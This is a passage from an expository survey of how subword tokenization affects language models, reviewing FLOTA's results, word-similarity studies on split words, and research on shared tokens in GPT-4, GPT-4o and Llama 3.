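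FLOTA's pseudocode looks up plain strings and has no rule for the ## that BERT puts on word-internal entries. BERT has no ##desirable, so for "undesirable" it must receive the word-initial entry, whose vector it learned from the ordinary word "desirable". DelBERT used a hyphen to get the same entry. FLOTA adds no hyphen, so BERT gets the same tokens as it would for the two separate words "un desirable", which people don't often write.

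### The hard words of the BERT study

The derived words that BERT misread in the superbizarre study are a good test of FLOTA. Every stem in that study's datasets is in BERT's vocabulary, so FLOTA can find a word's stem if the word contains it in full and FLOTA doesn't choose an overlapping entry first.

| Word | First piece | Letters left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| superbizarre | bizarre | super | super, bizarre |
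| inkinetic | kinetic | in | in, kinetic |
| promosque | mosque | pro | pro, mosque |
| overseasoned | overseas | oned | the stem is lost |

FLOTA keeps the right piece of "superbizarre" only because "bizarre" happens to be one letter longer than "superb". In "superbad", the longest entry is "superb" unless the vocabulary has the whole word, so FLOTA would split it into "superb", a word of praise, and "ad". "Promosque" (in favour of a mosque) is split correctly only if "promos" has no entry of its own, because "promos" is as long as "mosque" and starts earlier.

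FLOTA splits "overseasoned" in the wrong place, even if both "overseas" and "seasoned" are in the vocabulary. The two words are both eight letters long and overlap in "seas", so FLOTA can keep only one. It scans from the left and finds "overseas" first, so it makes the same mistake as BERT's own tokenizer.

FLOTA fails in another way on words such as "applausive". It can only return strings that appear in the word as written, and "applausive" doesn't contain "applause" because the e drops out before the suffix. "Isotopize" and "templatize" have the same problem with "isotope" and "template". DelBERT handles such words because it restores the missing e.

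FLOTA can also break words that the standard tokenizer splits correctly. BERT's tokenizer works from left to right and splits "unwearable" into un, ##wear and ##able. FLOTA can start its search anywhere in a word, which helps it find stems in the middle but also lets it pick out words that are there by accident. "Unwearable" contains "arable", so with a vocabulary that has "arable" but not "wearable", FLOTA would take "arable" first and then "un", losing the stem "wear".

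### Words that people had cut by hand

To see how often such accidents happen, Hofmann and colleagues tested FLOTA on the same two-part dictionary words as the standard tokenizers. The words came from CELEX and LADEC, two databases in which people had marked each word's parts. Each word is a prefix and a stem, a stem and a suffix, or a compound of two stems.

| Model | Exact match, own tokenizer | Exact match, FLOTA | Longest piece is a stem, own tokenizer | Longest piece is a stem, FLOTA |
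|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .664 | .896 | .797 | .876 |
| GPT-2 | .625 | .861 | .674 | .845 |
| XLNet | .724 | .922 | .845 | .900 |

An exact match means that the tokenizer splits a word into the same two parts that people marked. FLOTA removes about two thirds of BERT's errors and more than half of GPT-2's. It also lowers the average number of tokens per word from between 2.23 and 2.30 to 2.02 or 2.03.

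The rule for choosing test words favours FLOTA considerably. Both parts of every test word are in the vocabulary and the whole word isn't, so if FLOTA takes the longer part first, the other part is left over and the split is a perfect match. Going by the pseudocode, FLOTA can fail only if the vocabulary contains another string, at least as long as the longer part, that crosses the boundary between the two, as "overseas" does in "overseasoned". This seems to happen in roughly one word in ten for BERT, one in seven for GPT-2 and one in thirteen for XLNet.

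Rare words outside the test have other problems. The stem may have no entry in the vocabulary, the word may have three or four parts, or a suffix may have changed the spelling. These words are not in the table, so .896 applies only to words that BERT's vocabulary could already split correctly with a better rule.

The paper's third measure, morphological coverage, should carry less weight because it is lenient. It is the share of a word's parts that the first k tokens contain. At k = 2, FLOTA scores about 99% on all three models, while the standard tokenizers score between 87% and 90%. But in the paper's own example, the standard split of "undesirable" gets credit for covering "un", although the token is "und". BERT's reported coverage of .869 is also too high for exact matching. If only exact tokens counted, a two-part word that BERT's tokenizer failed to match could earn at most half a point,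 and BERT's coverage could not exceed .832.

### Sorting the titles of scientific papers

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether better cuts improve a model's performance by having it classify titles from the preprint server ArXiv. Within each of three fields (computer science, mathematics and physics), the model had to sort titles into the field's 20 most frequent subareas, such as "Computation and Language". Random guessing would be right about one time in twenty.

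The researchers made a small and a large version of the test, with 100 and 1,000 titles per subarea. Titles had three to ten words, and the sampling favoured those with many words that begin with a productive prefix, so the test has more of these troublesome words than ordinary titles do. The researchers fine-tuned each model twice, once with its own tokenizer and once with FLOTA, and chose k from 1 to 4 by the score on a separate set of titles. The scores below are F1 on the test titles, averaged over the three fields.

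| Model | Small, own tokenizer | Small, FLOTA | Large, own tokenizer | Large, FLOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .470 | .485 | .659 | .661 |
| GPT-2 | .324 | .382 | .507 | .542 |
| XLNet | .454 | .428 | .641 | .646 |

FLOTA helped in five of six comparisons, but only the GPT-2 gains look solid to me on these numbers. 

These gains appear in all three fields at both sizes, and the smallest is nearly three points. The small version has only 400 test titles per field, so the choice of titles alone can move a score by two or three points. BERT's gain on this version comes entirely from physics, where its score rose from .504 to .567, while its scores in computer science and mathematics fell slightly. On the large version, with 4,000 test titles per field, BERT gains only .002.

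The only loss, XLNet's on the small version, is just as unreliable, so neither result is a good basis for a theory. Most of the loss comes from computer science, where XLNet's score fell from .489 to .415. With ten times as many titles, its score in that field rose from .627 to .633. XLNet also gained slightly on the small set of titles that the researchers used to choose k.

Hofmann and colleagues explain the pattern by the size of the gap that FLOTA closes: GPT-2's tokenizer preserves morphemes least, so GPT-2 gains most. This explanation fits the results better when the gap is measured by how often the longest piece is a stem. FLOTA raised that share by .171 for GPT-2, .079 for BERT and .055 for XLNet. Exact matches fit less well, because FLOTA improved them about equally for BERT and GPT-2 (by .232 and .236), yet on the large version GPT-2 gained .035 and BERT almost nothing. Three models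 are too few to settle the matter, but it would make sense for topic classification to depend mostly on whether the stem is there.

### One piece per word

The effect of k supports the same reading. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on the small version with k from 1 to 4, and compared FLOTA with two simple ways of shortening the standard cut, which keep either its first k tokens or its k longest.

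FLOTA scored 43.6% at k = 1 and reached its best score, 45.4%, at k = 3. Keeping the first tokens of the standard cut gave 38.2% at k = 1 and 44.8% at k = 4. FLOTA is more than five points ahead when each word may have only one token, but its best score is just 0.6 points above the standard tokenizer's score with four. For BERT and these titles, then, FLOTA's advantage is that it fits the useful part of a word into fewer tokens.

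At k = 1, FLOTA turns "undesirable" and "desirable" into the same input, because it drops every prefix and suffix that isn't part of a longer vocabulary entry. The researchers had chosen the titles for the prefixes they contain, yet the score falls by less than two points, so the models don't often use affixes to sort titles. FLOTA's results on titles therefore can't show whether splitting words better helps a model understand "un-". The superbizarre tasks had the same limitation.

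Hofmann and colleagues note that FLOTA often discards suffixes when k is small. They expect this to hurt tasks that depend on grammar, such as labelling each word as a noun, verb or adjective. In English, suffixes such as "-ness" and "-ize" are often the best clue to a word's part of speech.

Fewer tokens also mean less computation, though the saving is modest at the settings that scored best. For the physics titles in the large version, BERT's own tokenizer produced 12.9 tokens per title on average, and FLOTA produced 8.3 at k = 1, 10.5 at k = 2, 11.4 at k = 3 and 11.6 at k = 4. The other two models have similar figures. Attention computation grows with the square of the length, so going from 12.9 to 11.4 tokens saves roughly a fifth of it, and going to 8.3 saves more than half.

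### Missing spaces

FLOTA's clearest advantage came from a test that has little to do with morphemes. Hofmann and colleagues removed each space in a title with a probability of 0.3, which takes out about two of the six spaces in a seven-word title. They did this only in the evaluation, so none of the models had been trained on titles with missing spaces. These are the scores on the large test set.

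| Model | Own tokenizer, intact | Own tokenizer, spaces missing | FLOTA, intact | FLOTA, spaces missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | .659 | .554 | .661 | .632 |
| GPT-2 | .507 | .463 | .542 | .518 |
| XLNet | .641 | .589 | .646 | .623 |

BERT lost more than ten points with its own tokenizer and less than three with FLOTA. On the small version, FLOTA also scored higher for all three models, including XLNet (.421 against .397), although it had lowered XLNet's scores on intact titles.

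If a title contains "quantumgravity", WordPiece takes "quantum" from the front. Like a stem after a prefix, "gravity" then needs an entry marked with ##, which few stems have. FLOTA looks for the longest entry wherever it starts, so it finds both words if both have entries. The limit of k pieces now covers two words instead of one, but two whole words need only two pieces.

FLOTA suits text with missing spaces, such as some scanned documents and hashtags, because it searches for whole words inside a string. It would be less suited to a misspelling in the middle of a stem, because the wrong letter destroys the string FLOTA searches for, but the paper did not test this.

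### Word similarity: a loss everywhere

The strongest evidence against FLOTA comes from *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, which tested the vectors of individual words rather than the labels of whole titles. The researchers used SPLIT-SIM, a set of word pairs with reference scores for similarity in meaning. They gave BERT ten sentences for each word and averaged the hidden states of the word's tokens (their vectors after a given layer) into one vector per word. Then they checked whether pairs with similar vectors also had high reference scores. In the table, 100 would mean that BERT ranks the pairs exactly as the reference does, and 0 that the two rankings are unrelated. The researchers ran FLOTA with k = 3, the best value in the title experiment.

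| Words | All pairs, own tokenizer | All pairs, FLOTA | Both words split, own tokenizer | Both words split, FLOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 38 | 35 | 43 | 34 |
| Verbs with one sense | 33 | 27 | 41 | 25 |
| Nouns with several senses | 33 | 28 | 41 | 29 |
| Verbs with several senses | 30 | 24 | 33 | 16 |

FLOTA lowered the score for every kind of word, including when the researchers weighted the pieces by length or used only the longest piece. The "all pairs" columns understate the drop because they include pairs of single-token words, which FLOTA does not change. Among pairs where both words are split, the score for verbs with several senses fell by half.

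The researchers give two reasons. One is that FLOTA drops letters. Depending on the kind of word, between 9.8% and 20.8% of the pairs with a split word had at least one word with a part missing. For words with several senses, these incomplete pairs did consistently worse than the complete ones. Among noun pairs with one split word, for instance, the incomplete pairs scored 22 and the complete ones 33. For words with one sense, the result was mostly the reverse. When both words were split nouns, the incomplete pairs scored 41 and the complete ones 31. Even the complete pairs scored below BERT's ordinary result in all eight groups that the study compared, so lost letters can't be the main cause.

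The remaining reason is that BERT was originally trained only on the sequences that WordPiece produces, not on FLOTA's cuts. Fine-tuning could adapt its weights to the new sequences in the title experiment, but the researchers ran the similarity test without fine-tuning. They also point out that a title classifier works from a single vector for the whole sequence, so an advantage there need not appear in the vectors of individual words.

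This fits the superbizarre study's account of stored and computed meanings, in which a better split can do harm if it replaces a sequence the model has already learned. The words in SPLIT-SIM are real dictionary words, and although the split ones are uncommon, most of them appeared in BERT's training text. By a rough calculation from the frequencies the study reports, a typical word from the pairs of split nouns with one sense would have occurred there about a hundred times, and a typical word from the pairs of split verbs with several senses about six hundred times. The more frequent group also lost more (17 points against 9). The two groups in between don't follow this pattern as clearly, so this is only a hint.

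The similarity test can't show whether cutting words at morpheme boundaries harms their meaning, because FLOTA changes both how well the cuts align with those boundaries and how familiar they are to BERT. Here the change in familiarity seems to have outweighed the change in alignment. Separating the two effects would require continuing BERT's general training on text cut by FLOTA and then measuring similarity again, which neither study did.

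### Training with FLOTA from the start

If unfamiliar cuts were FLOTA's only problem, a model trained only on FLOTA's cuts should do well. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* reports a test close to this from 2023, with a bad result. ChapGTP was an entry in the BabyLM challenge, in which teams train a model from scratch on about as much language as a child hears. The limit in ChapGTP's category was 10 million words. The model has 43.5 million parameters and a BPE tokenizer with a vocabulary of 10,000 entries.

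With FLOTA in place of the ordinary tokenizer, the model scored 57.8 on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing gives 50. The versions with the ordinary tokenizer scored between 73.1 and 76.6, depending mainly on how long the team trained them. FLOTA cut the model's margin over chance by about two thirds. The team didn't report the FLOTA version's scores on the other benchmarks.

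The team suspected the small vocabulary was the cause, but still found the size of the drop surprising. A vocabulary of 10,000 holds fewer stems, and FLOTA can't keep a stem that isn't in the vocabulary. The lost suffixes may be a better explanation. Many BLiMP pairs differ only in a word's form, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". If a tokenizer drops the final s because it has used up its k pieces, the two sentences become the same input and the model can only guess. This can't account for every pair, because frequent verbs have vocabulary entries for both forms. The result fits the FLOTA paper's warning about tasks that depend on grammar, and it suggests that FLOTA is a poor choice for training a model from scratch, although a single run by one team is weak evidence.

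FLOTA has been used more recently in medicine. In *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew*, Golan Hashiloni, Kasabe Nokai and colleagues (2025) adapted DictaBERT 2.0, a Hebrew BERT-type model, to the notes of a hospital in Tel Aviv. They continued its training on about five million records and added 2,011 medical tokens to its vocabulary of 128,000.

The researchers tried FLOTA because of Hebrew spelling. Hebrew writes "and" and "the" as prefixes, so "and the adrenaline" is a single written word. A tokenizer that matches from the front can miss a new token for "adrenaline" in that position, so the token's vector never gets trained. FLOTA would find the token. The researchers therefore used FLOTA in the continued training as well as in fine-tuning, which removes the objection that the model had no chance to learn the new cuts.

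They then tested whether the model could tell which of two events in a patient's record came first. FLOTA made no significant difference, either on records from internal medicine and emergency wards or on records from a cancer clinic. It didn't save tokens either. On 10,000 records it produced 1,321,248 tokens, compared with 1,318,682 for WordPiece with the same vocabulary. Taking a piece from the middle of a word can leave short leftovers on both sides, which may have cancelled out the savings from longer pieces.

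The null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the order of two events depends much more on the surrounding sentence than on how the tokenizer splits a drug's name. The two test sets, with 503 and 283 examples, were also too small to show a gain of about one point.

Hofmann and colleagues also expect FLOTA to inherit the tokenizer's weaknesses in languages such as Arabic, where word formation doesn't simply add pieces at the ends. The Arabic words for "book" (kitāb) and "writer" (kātib) share the root k-t-b, but vowels separate its consonants, so the root doesn't appear as an unbroken string in either word. Hebrew builds many of its words in the same way. FLOTA can separate "and the" from "adrenaline" in Hebrew, but it can't find a root whose letters are not next to each other.

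## Do split words carry worse meanings? Similarity studies

The DelBERT and FLOTA experiments changed how words were split and measured the effect. Other studies compare words as the tokenizer already splits them. If a model represents split words poorly, it should be worse at ranking them by similarity of meaning. This approach needs no new training, so it works even on commercial models such as GPT-4, which outsiders can't retrain. But the words a tokenizer splits aren't a random sample, so a difference in scores may come from the words themselves.

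### Scoring similarity against a reference

The usual measure of how alike two word vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The FLOTA comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only how closely the order of the pairs by cosine matches their order in the reference, so a model whose cosines all lie between .8 and .9 can still get a perfect score.

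For *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) built SPLIT-SIM, the set of word pairs on which FLOTA lowered BERT's scores. They built it because existing sets contain few split words. In SimLex-999, a standard list of word pairs with human ratings, BERT's tokenizer keeps both words whole in 96% of the pairs.

Their reference scores come from WordNet, a database that arranges the senses of nouns and verbs in a tree of ever more general concepts. Two senses get a high score if their closest shared ancestor lies deep in the tree:

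score = 2 × depth(ancestor) / (depth(sense 1) + depth(sense 2))

"Accordion" and "guitar" score .80, "tomfoolery" and "loafing" .63, and "ethanol" and "fuel" .46. For words with several senses, the score is that of the two most similar senses. These scores only roughly match human judgement, correlating with people's ratings on SimLex-999 at .55 for nouns and .39 for verbs. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the word's contexts and from the overlapping strings of letters inside it. They found the same tendencies, with few exceptions.

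### Single-token words against split words

SPLIT-SIM has 100,050 pairs, grouped by whether the words are nouns or verbs and whether they have one sense or several. In each group, BERT's tokenizer splits neither word in a third of the pairs, one word in a third, and both in a third. A smaller "balanced" version keeps only words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion words of general text. These are BERT's correlations, multiplied by 100.

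| Words | All: neither split | All: one split | All: both split | Balanced: neither split | Balanced: one split | Balanced: both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 49 | 41 | 43 | 52 | 47 | 44 |
| Verbs, one sense | 43 | 33 | 41 | 53 | 39 | 42 |
| Nouns, several senses | 38 | 38 | 41 | 39 | 45 | 41 |
| Verbs, several senses | 37 | 34 | 33 | 46 | 39 | 39 |

BERT ranks pairs with split words less accurately in three of the four groups, even when word frequencies are balanced. The exception is nouns with several senses, where it ranks pairs with split words at least as accurately. ELECTRA (a model with BERT's vocabulary and a different training method) and XLNet show the same exception. Garí Soler and colleagues suspected that single-token nouns might be unusually ambiguous, but verbs turned out to be more ambiguous, and they left the exception unexplained.

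The balanced set also only partly evens out word frequency. In the full set, a typical single-token noun with one sense is about 160 times as frequent as a typical split one, and in the balanced set it is still about four times as frequent. The balanced groups are small too, with only 387 pairs of one-sense verbs, and for BERT only the gaps among one-sense nouns are statistically reliable.

CharacterBERT is a better control than frequency. This version of BERT builds one vector per word from its characters, so it never splits a word. If splitting causes the damage, CharacterBERT should do equally well on words that BERT splits and words that BERT keeps whole. This table gives the change in score from pairs in which BERT splits neither word to pairs in which it splits both.

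| Words | BERT, all pairs | CharacterBERT, all pairs | BERT, balanced | CharacterBERT, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | −6 | −1 | −8 | −5 |
| Verbs, one sense | −2 | −4 | −11 | −22 |
| Nouns, several senses | +3 | +12 | +2 | −1 |
| Verbs, several senses | −4 | 0 | −7 | −11 |

On the full set, CharacterBERT mostly holds steady where BERT drops, as we would expect if splitting did harm. On the balanced set, CharacterBERT drops about as much as BERT or more. So at least part of the gap in the balanced set comes from the words themselves, which are harder to place in WordNet's tree even for a model that reads them whole. The words may also explain the exception, nouns with several senses, because on the full set CharacterBERT's rise for these nouns is four times BERT's.

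The surrounding sentences made up some of the difference. Each vector in SPLIT-SIM is an average over ten sentences. When the researchers gave BERT the bare words instead, scores for pairs of one-sense nouns fell by 14 to 18 points if both words were split and by 9 to 15 if neither was, so context helps whole words nearly as much as it helps split ones.

### Words whose root survives the cut

Some splits keep a word's root in one piece and others break it. BERT's tokenizer cuts "saltshaker" into salts, ##hak, ##er, which breaks "shake". Garí Soler and colleagues looked up roots in MorphoLex, a database of English word structure, and compared word pairs in which both roots stayed whole with pairs in which at least one was broken. The table covers pairs in which both words are split.

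| Model | Nouns, one sense: kept | Broken | Nouns, several senses: kept | Broken | Verbs, several senses: kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 | 40 | 52 | 38 | 48 | 32 |
| ELECTRA | 51 | 43 | 57 | 41 | 50 | 30 |
| XLNet | 58 | 43 | 51 | 42 | 44 | 33 |
| CharacterBERT | 38 | 43 | 36 | 41 | 54 | 30 |

For nouns with several senses, this is good evidence that breaking roots does harm. BERT scores 52 on words whose roots are kept whole and 38 on words with a broken root. CharacterBERT does slightly better on the second group, so those words are not harder in themselves.

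The verb results are less convincing. In the last row, CharacterBERT has a gap of 24 points on verbs, larger than BERT's 16, even though it doesn't use BERT's splits. Verbs whose roots BERT breaks therefore seem to be harder for some other reason. Some groups may also be small, since the researchers guarantee only 149 pairs in each, and a correlation from 149 pairs can easily be off by six points.

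The number of pieces mattered less than the researchers had expected. They divided the pairs in which both words were split into those with at most five tokens in total and those with more. For one-sense nouns, BERT scored 37 on the pairs with fewer tokens and 49 on those with more. For one-sense verbs, it scored 35 and 51. Words with several senses showed little difference. Splitting words into more tokens breaks roots more often, so given these results, a broken root can't be the main factor in how well BERT represents a split word.

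### Two split words look too much alike

By design, the reference scores in SPLIT-SIM have the same spread whether BERT's tokenizer splits neither word, one word or both. BERT's cosine similarities, however, are clearly higher on average when both words are split. This difference doesn't affect rank correlations within one kind of pair, but it lowers the correlation when the kinds are mixed. For one-sense nouns, BERT scores 49, 41 and 43 on the three kinds separately and only 38 on all of them together.

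A fixed similarity threshold for deciding whether two words mean the same is unreliable for split words. Garí Soler and colleagues showed this with Word-in-Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They set the threshold on single-token words and applied it to split ones. BERT got 18 of the 97 split pairs with different meanings right. When half the pairs had the same meaning and half had different meanings, its accuracy was 57% on split words and 70% on single-token words. CharacterBERT scored 66% on split words and 67% on single-token words.

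The researchers suggest that BERT's word-internal tokens, marked ##, lie closer together because they occur in similar positions. The difference is tiny, though (an average cosine of .46 between random ## tokens and .44 between others). CharacterBERT also gave higher similarities to SPLIT-SIM pairs that BERT splits, so rare words may get higher similarities for reasons unrelated to splitting. In the Word-in-Context test, CharacterBERT showed no such inflation, which fits the idea that splitting matters there.

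### Chinese characters that share a first token

Two split words can also share a token. *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (Haslett, 2025) tests whether this makes a model treat the words as related. It covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2023 or 2024.

Chinese is a convenient case because of an accident in how computers store it. Characters contain semantic radicals, components that often hint at the meaning, such as the grass radical in the characters for "tea" and "stem". The standard encoding, UTF-8, stores a Chinese character as three bytes and orders characters by radical, so those with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 use BPE tokenizers that start from bytes instead of letters, so when a tokenizer splits a character in two, the first token is often a clue to the radical, though not a reliable one.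 Two characters that begin with the same token share a radical about 70% of the time in GPT-4, 94% in GPT-4o and 92% in Llama 3, compared with about 2% for random pairs.

Haslett paired each key character with four others, matched for frequency. One shared both its radical and its first token, one shared only the radical, one shared only the first token, and one shared neither. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, 骆 ("camel", with the horse radical) shares its first token with 骶 ("tailbone"), which has the bone radical, but not with 驸 ("extra horse"), which also has the horse radical.

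In one task, the models answered whether two characters contain the same radical. In another, they picked the odd one out of five characters, four of which shared both a radical and a first token. The figures below are changes in probability when the compared character shares the token or the radical. Each figure controls for the other factor and for the characters' similarity according to fastText, which treats a single character as a whole and ignores its bytes.

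| Model | Answers "same radical": shared token | Shared radical | Chosen as odd one out: shared token | Shared radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +.224 | +.568 | −.294 | −.448 |
| GPT-4o | +.542 | +.365 | −.455 | −.218 |
| Llama 3 | +.434 | +.187 | −.425 | −.239 |

All three models have learned something about radicals that can't be inferred from the tokens, since they gave more "same radical" answers when characters shared a radical, even if the tokens differed. But for GPT-4o and Llama 3, a shared token affected the answers more than a shared radical did, even when the question was about radicals. Haslett attributes the difference from GPT-4 to the test items. GPT-4 splits 89% of the 4,895 characters in his list, while GPT-4o splits only 57%, mostly rare ones, so the GPT-4o items are rarer characters that the model has learned less about. There are also fewer of them, 130 key characters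 compared with 1,286 for GPT-4.

In the task that tests meaning most directly, the models rated how similar two characters are in meaning from 1 to 5, with no mention of radicals. A shared first token raised the rating by 0.26 points for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3, again with radical and fastText similarity held constant. The table reports 0.59 for GPT-4, but it gives the same number for a shared radical with a very different test statistic, so one of the two must be a misprint.

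Haslett tested whether models do better with characters that aren't split, by asking if two Chinese characters share a radical. Some characters were one token, and the tokenizer split others into three single bytes. When the characters did share a radical, GPT-4 gave "yes" an average probability of .986 for three-token characters and .219 for single-token ones. For GPT-4o the figures were .999 and .432, though the three-token figure comes from only 17 pairs. The single-token characters were more frequent, so rarity can't explain the result. However, a model can pass the three-token version by checking whether the first tokens match, because nearly all characters with the same radical share a first byte. A single token hides a character's bytes, which makes questions about its form harder, but the model can still store its meaning in the token's vector.

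### Suffixes in twelve European languages

Haslett ran the odd-one-out task on inflected words in ten Indo-European languages plus Finnish and Hungarian. Four of the five words ended in the same suffix, which was also their last token. The fifth word varied. For example, the French words "portons", "sortons", "perdons" and "nichons" all end in the token "ons", which marks the first person plural. "Entrons" has the same suffix, but GPT-4 splits it so that the last token is "rons". Similarly, the English words "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" end in the token "ing", while "whimpering" ends in the token "pering".

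| Fifth word | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same suffix, same last token | about 20% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Same suffix, different last token | 34% | 34% | 26% |
| Different suffix | over 90% | over 90% | about 60% |

The percentages show how often each model picked the fifth word; random guessing would give 20%. A misplaced cut raised the rate by 14 percentage points for the GPT models and 6 for Llama 3, far less than a real difference in suffix did. The effect was significant for all three models in English, the language most common in their training data. It was inconsistent in the smaller samples, with no reliable effect for GPT-4 in Hungarian, GPT-4o in Finnish or Swedish, or Llama 3 in five of the twelve languages.

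The question has no correct answer when all five words carry the same suffix, and the prompt doesn't ask about meaning. A model that picks "entrons" may be reacting to its spelling and still know that it means "we enter". The result is firm evidence that the last token influences how models group words, but the ratings of Chinese characters are stronger evidence that models misunderstand words. Haslett also expects the effect to shrink when words appear in sentences, as they nearly always do.

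### Shared tokens are often a good clue

Treating words that share a token as related makes sense only if tokens aren't arbitrary. Haslett and Cai (2025) measured how arbitrary they are in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* For 41 languages and the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, they drew 100,000 word pairs of each of three kinds. Some pairs share a token, as "baton" and "bathe" share "bat". Others share a string of letters that isn't a token but has a token's typical length, as "baton" and "glutton" share "ton". The rest are random, like "baton" and "dog". They measured the similarity of each pair as the cosine between the words' vectors from fastText or from word2vec, a similar method that ignores spelling.

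Word pairs that share a token were more similar than the other two kinds of pair, with both sets of vectors and all three tokenizers. In Tagalog, for example, the average fastText cosine was .201 for pairs that share a GPT-4 token, .178 for pairs that share a string of the same length and .135 for random pairs. So about two thirds of the advantage over random pairs comes from sharing a string, whether or not it is a token. Averaged over languages, pairs that share a token were more similar than pairs that share a string of equal length by about 12% with fastText and 8% with word2vec.

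Shared morphemes explain some of this similarity. Pairs that share a token also share a morpheme more often than the control pairs do, though the token often differs from the morpheme. For GPT-4, the two matched in only 32% of pairs that shared both. "Encodings" and "encodified", for example, share the token enc, which is not an English morpheme, but both words are built on "code". When Haslett and Cai removed all pairs with a common morpheme, the remaining pairs that shared a token were still more alike than the controls. They point to historically related words such as "purse" and "bursary", which a list of modern morphemes would not connect. However, a program identified the morphemes, so some of the remaining similarity may come from morphemes it missed.

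With GPT-2's tokenizer, tokens did better than equally long strings only in the 26 languages written in the Latin alphabet. With GPT-4's, they also did better in the languages written in Cyrillic, and with GPT-4o's, they did better in nearly all 41 languages.

Haslett and Cai measured the tokens but took their vectors from other methods, so the study doesn't show what a language model does with the clue. But it makes the behaviour of GPT-4 and related models easier to understand. A model that treats words with a common token as related will be right more often than chance. The characters for "camel" and "tailbone" are exceptions, and Haslett's experiments contain many exceptions because he chose them to separate tokens from radicals.

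### What people do with the same pairs

In *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025) looked for the same inflation in ordinary words of 17 languages, then checked how human readers respond to shared tokens. Their human data come from an international project on priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after a related one. Volunteers saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a word. French speakers, for example, took 628 milliseconds on average to recognise "morphine" after "aspirine" and 690 after "conclusion". GPT-4o and Llama 3 split both drug names so that each ends in the token "ine".

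The researchers compared three measures with fastText: GPT-4o's ratings of how related two words are, its choices in an odd-one-out task, and the cosines of hidden states in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. For pairs that share a token, the correlation with fastText fell from .220 to .054 for the ratings, from .381 to .264 for the odd-one-out choices and from .259 to .135 for the cosines. Pairs that are unrelated according to fastText still got high ratings if they shared a token, so the effect isn't limited to Chinese.

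The volunteers also recognised a word faster when the word before it ended in the same token, and the gain was larger than the shared letters alone would predict. The extra effect had a coefficient of 0.06, compared with an average priming effect of 0.14, both in standard deviations of response time. As in earlier research, short shared beginnings sped up recognition and long ones slowed it down, but here the pattern appeared only when the shared beginning was a token.

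A second set of volunteers had named the first English words that came to mind for a cue. When few words are close in meaning to the cue, people tend to fall back on words that sound similar, such as "urinal" for "diurnal". Token overlap predicted this tendency, and overlap in other strings of letters did not improve the prediction.

So the strings that BPE finds by counting seem to be units that people also use in reading, perhaps because frequent strings are useful to both BPE and readers. But the human results concern how fast people recognise a word and which words come to mind. They don't show that people think "morphine" and "aspirine" are closer in meaning because both end in "ine". On two of the three measures, shared tokens also weakened the match between the models and human priming, and Haslett and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on tokens when they represent meaning.

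Models can also miss a resemblance because no token captures it. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five models an Italian word and two invented ones and asked which invented word was closer in meaning. Italian speakers had answered the same 50 questions. FastText agreed with their individual choices 66.3% of the time, and the models agreed between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where 50% is chance. FastText uses every overlapping string in an invented word, while a language model receives the word split in only one way. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "mesetta" into mes, etta, which isolates a real diminutive suffix, but its split of "silargloipe" into sil, arg, lo, ipe isolates nothing useful. Chen and colleagues suggest these splits as a possible explanation but don't test it. Another possible explanation is that four of the five models learned mainly from English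 text. The only model to beat chance was Minerva, which had Italian as one of its primary training languages.

### Why natural cuts say little about cause

Frequent words, which get their own tokens, differ from rare ones in how many senses they have, how they are structured and how often the model has seen them. Researchers can match words on some of these properties, as Garí Soler and colleagues did for frequency, but their counts come from general text, while BERT's vocabulary reflects the text that Google used to build it. If two nouns are equally common in general text and only one has its own token, that noun was probably more common in Google's text. BERT would then have seen it more often in training, and we would mistake the benefit of that extra training for an effect of the token.

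Haslett's design is stronger because it compares the same key character with partners that differ in one respect at a time. It can show that a shared token raises judged similarity, but not how GPT-4 would treat 骆 under another tokenizer. As Haslett notes, it also leaves open whether the tokens affect the model during the task or had already skewed its representations in training.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, isolated the effect of having a token by using the fact that BPE stops adding tokens at a preset limit. With a limit of 32,000, the string in place 31,990 gets a token and the string in place 32,010 doesn't, although the two are almost equally frequent. The researchers trained their own models, recorded how much probability each model gave to the strings near the limit, and fitted a trend line with a jump at the limit. The size of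 the jump is the effect of the token. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings just outside, a gap of 2.88, so having a token made a string about 17 times as probable. With 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1, or a factor of 2.7, which was no smaller than with 340 million. During training, the gap shrank early on, then widened as the models improved.

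This settles the direction of cause for prediction but not for meaning, since a model can predict a split word less well and still represent its meaning well. The same study design would work for similarity scores if researchers knew which strings had just missed the vocabulary. Developers rarely publish that list, even for open models, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models.

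## Tests with negative prefixes and invented words

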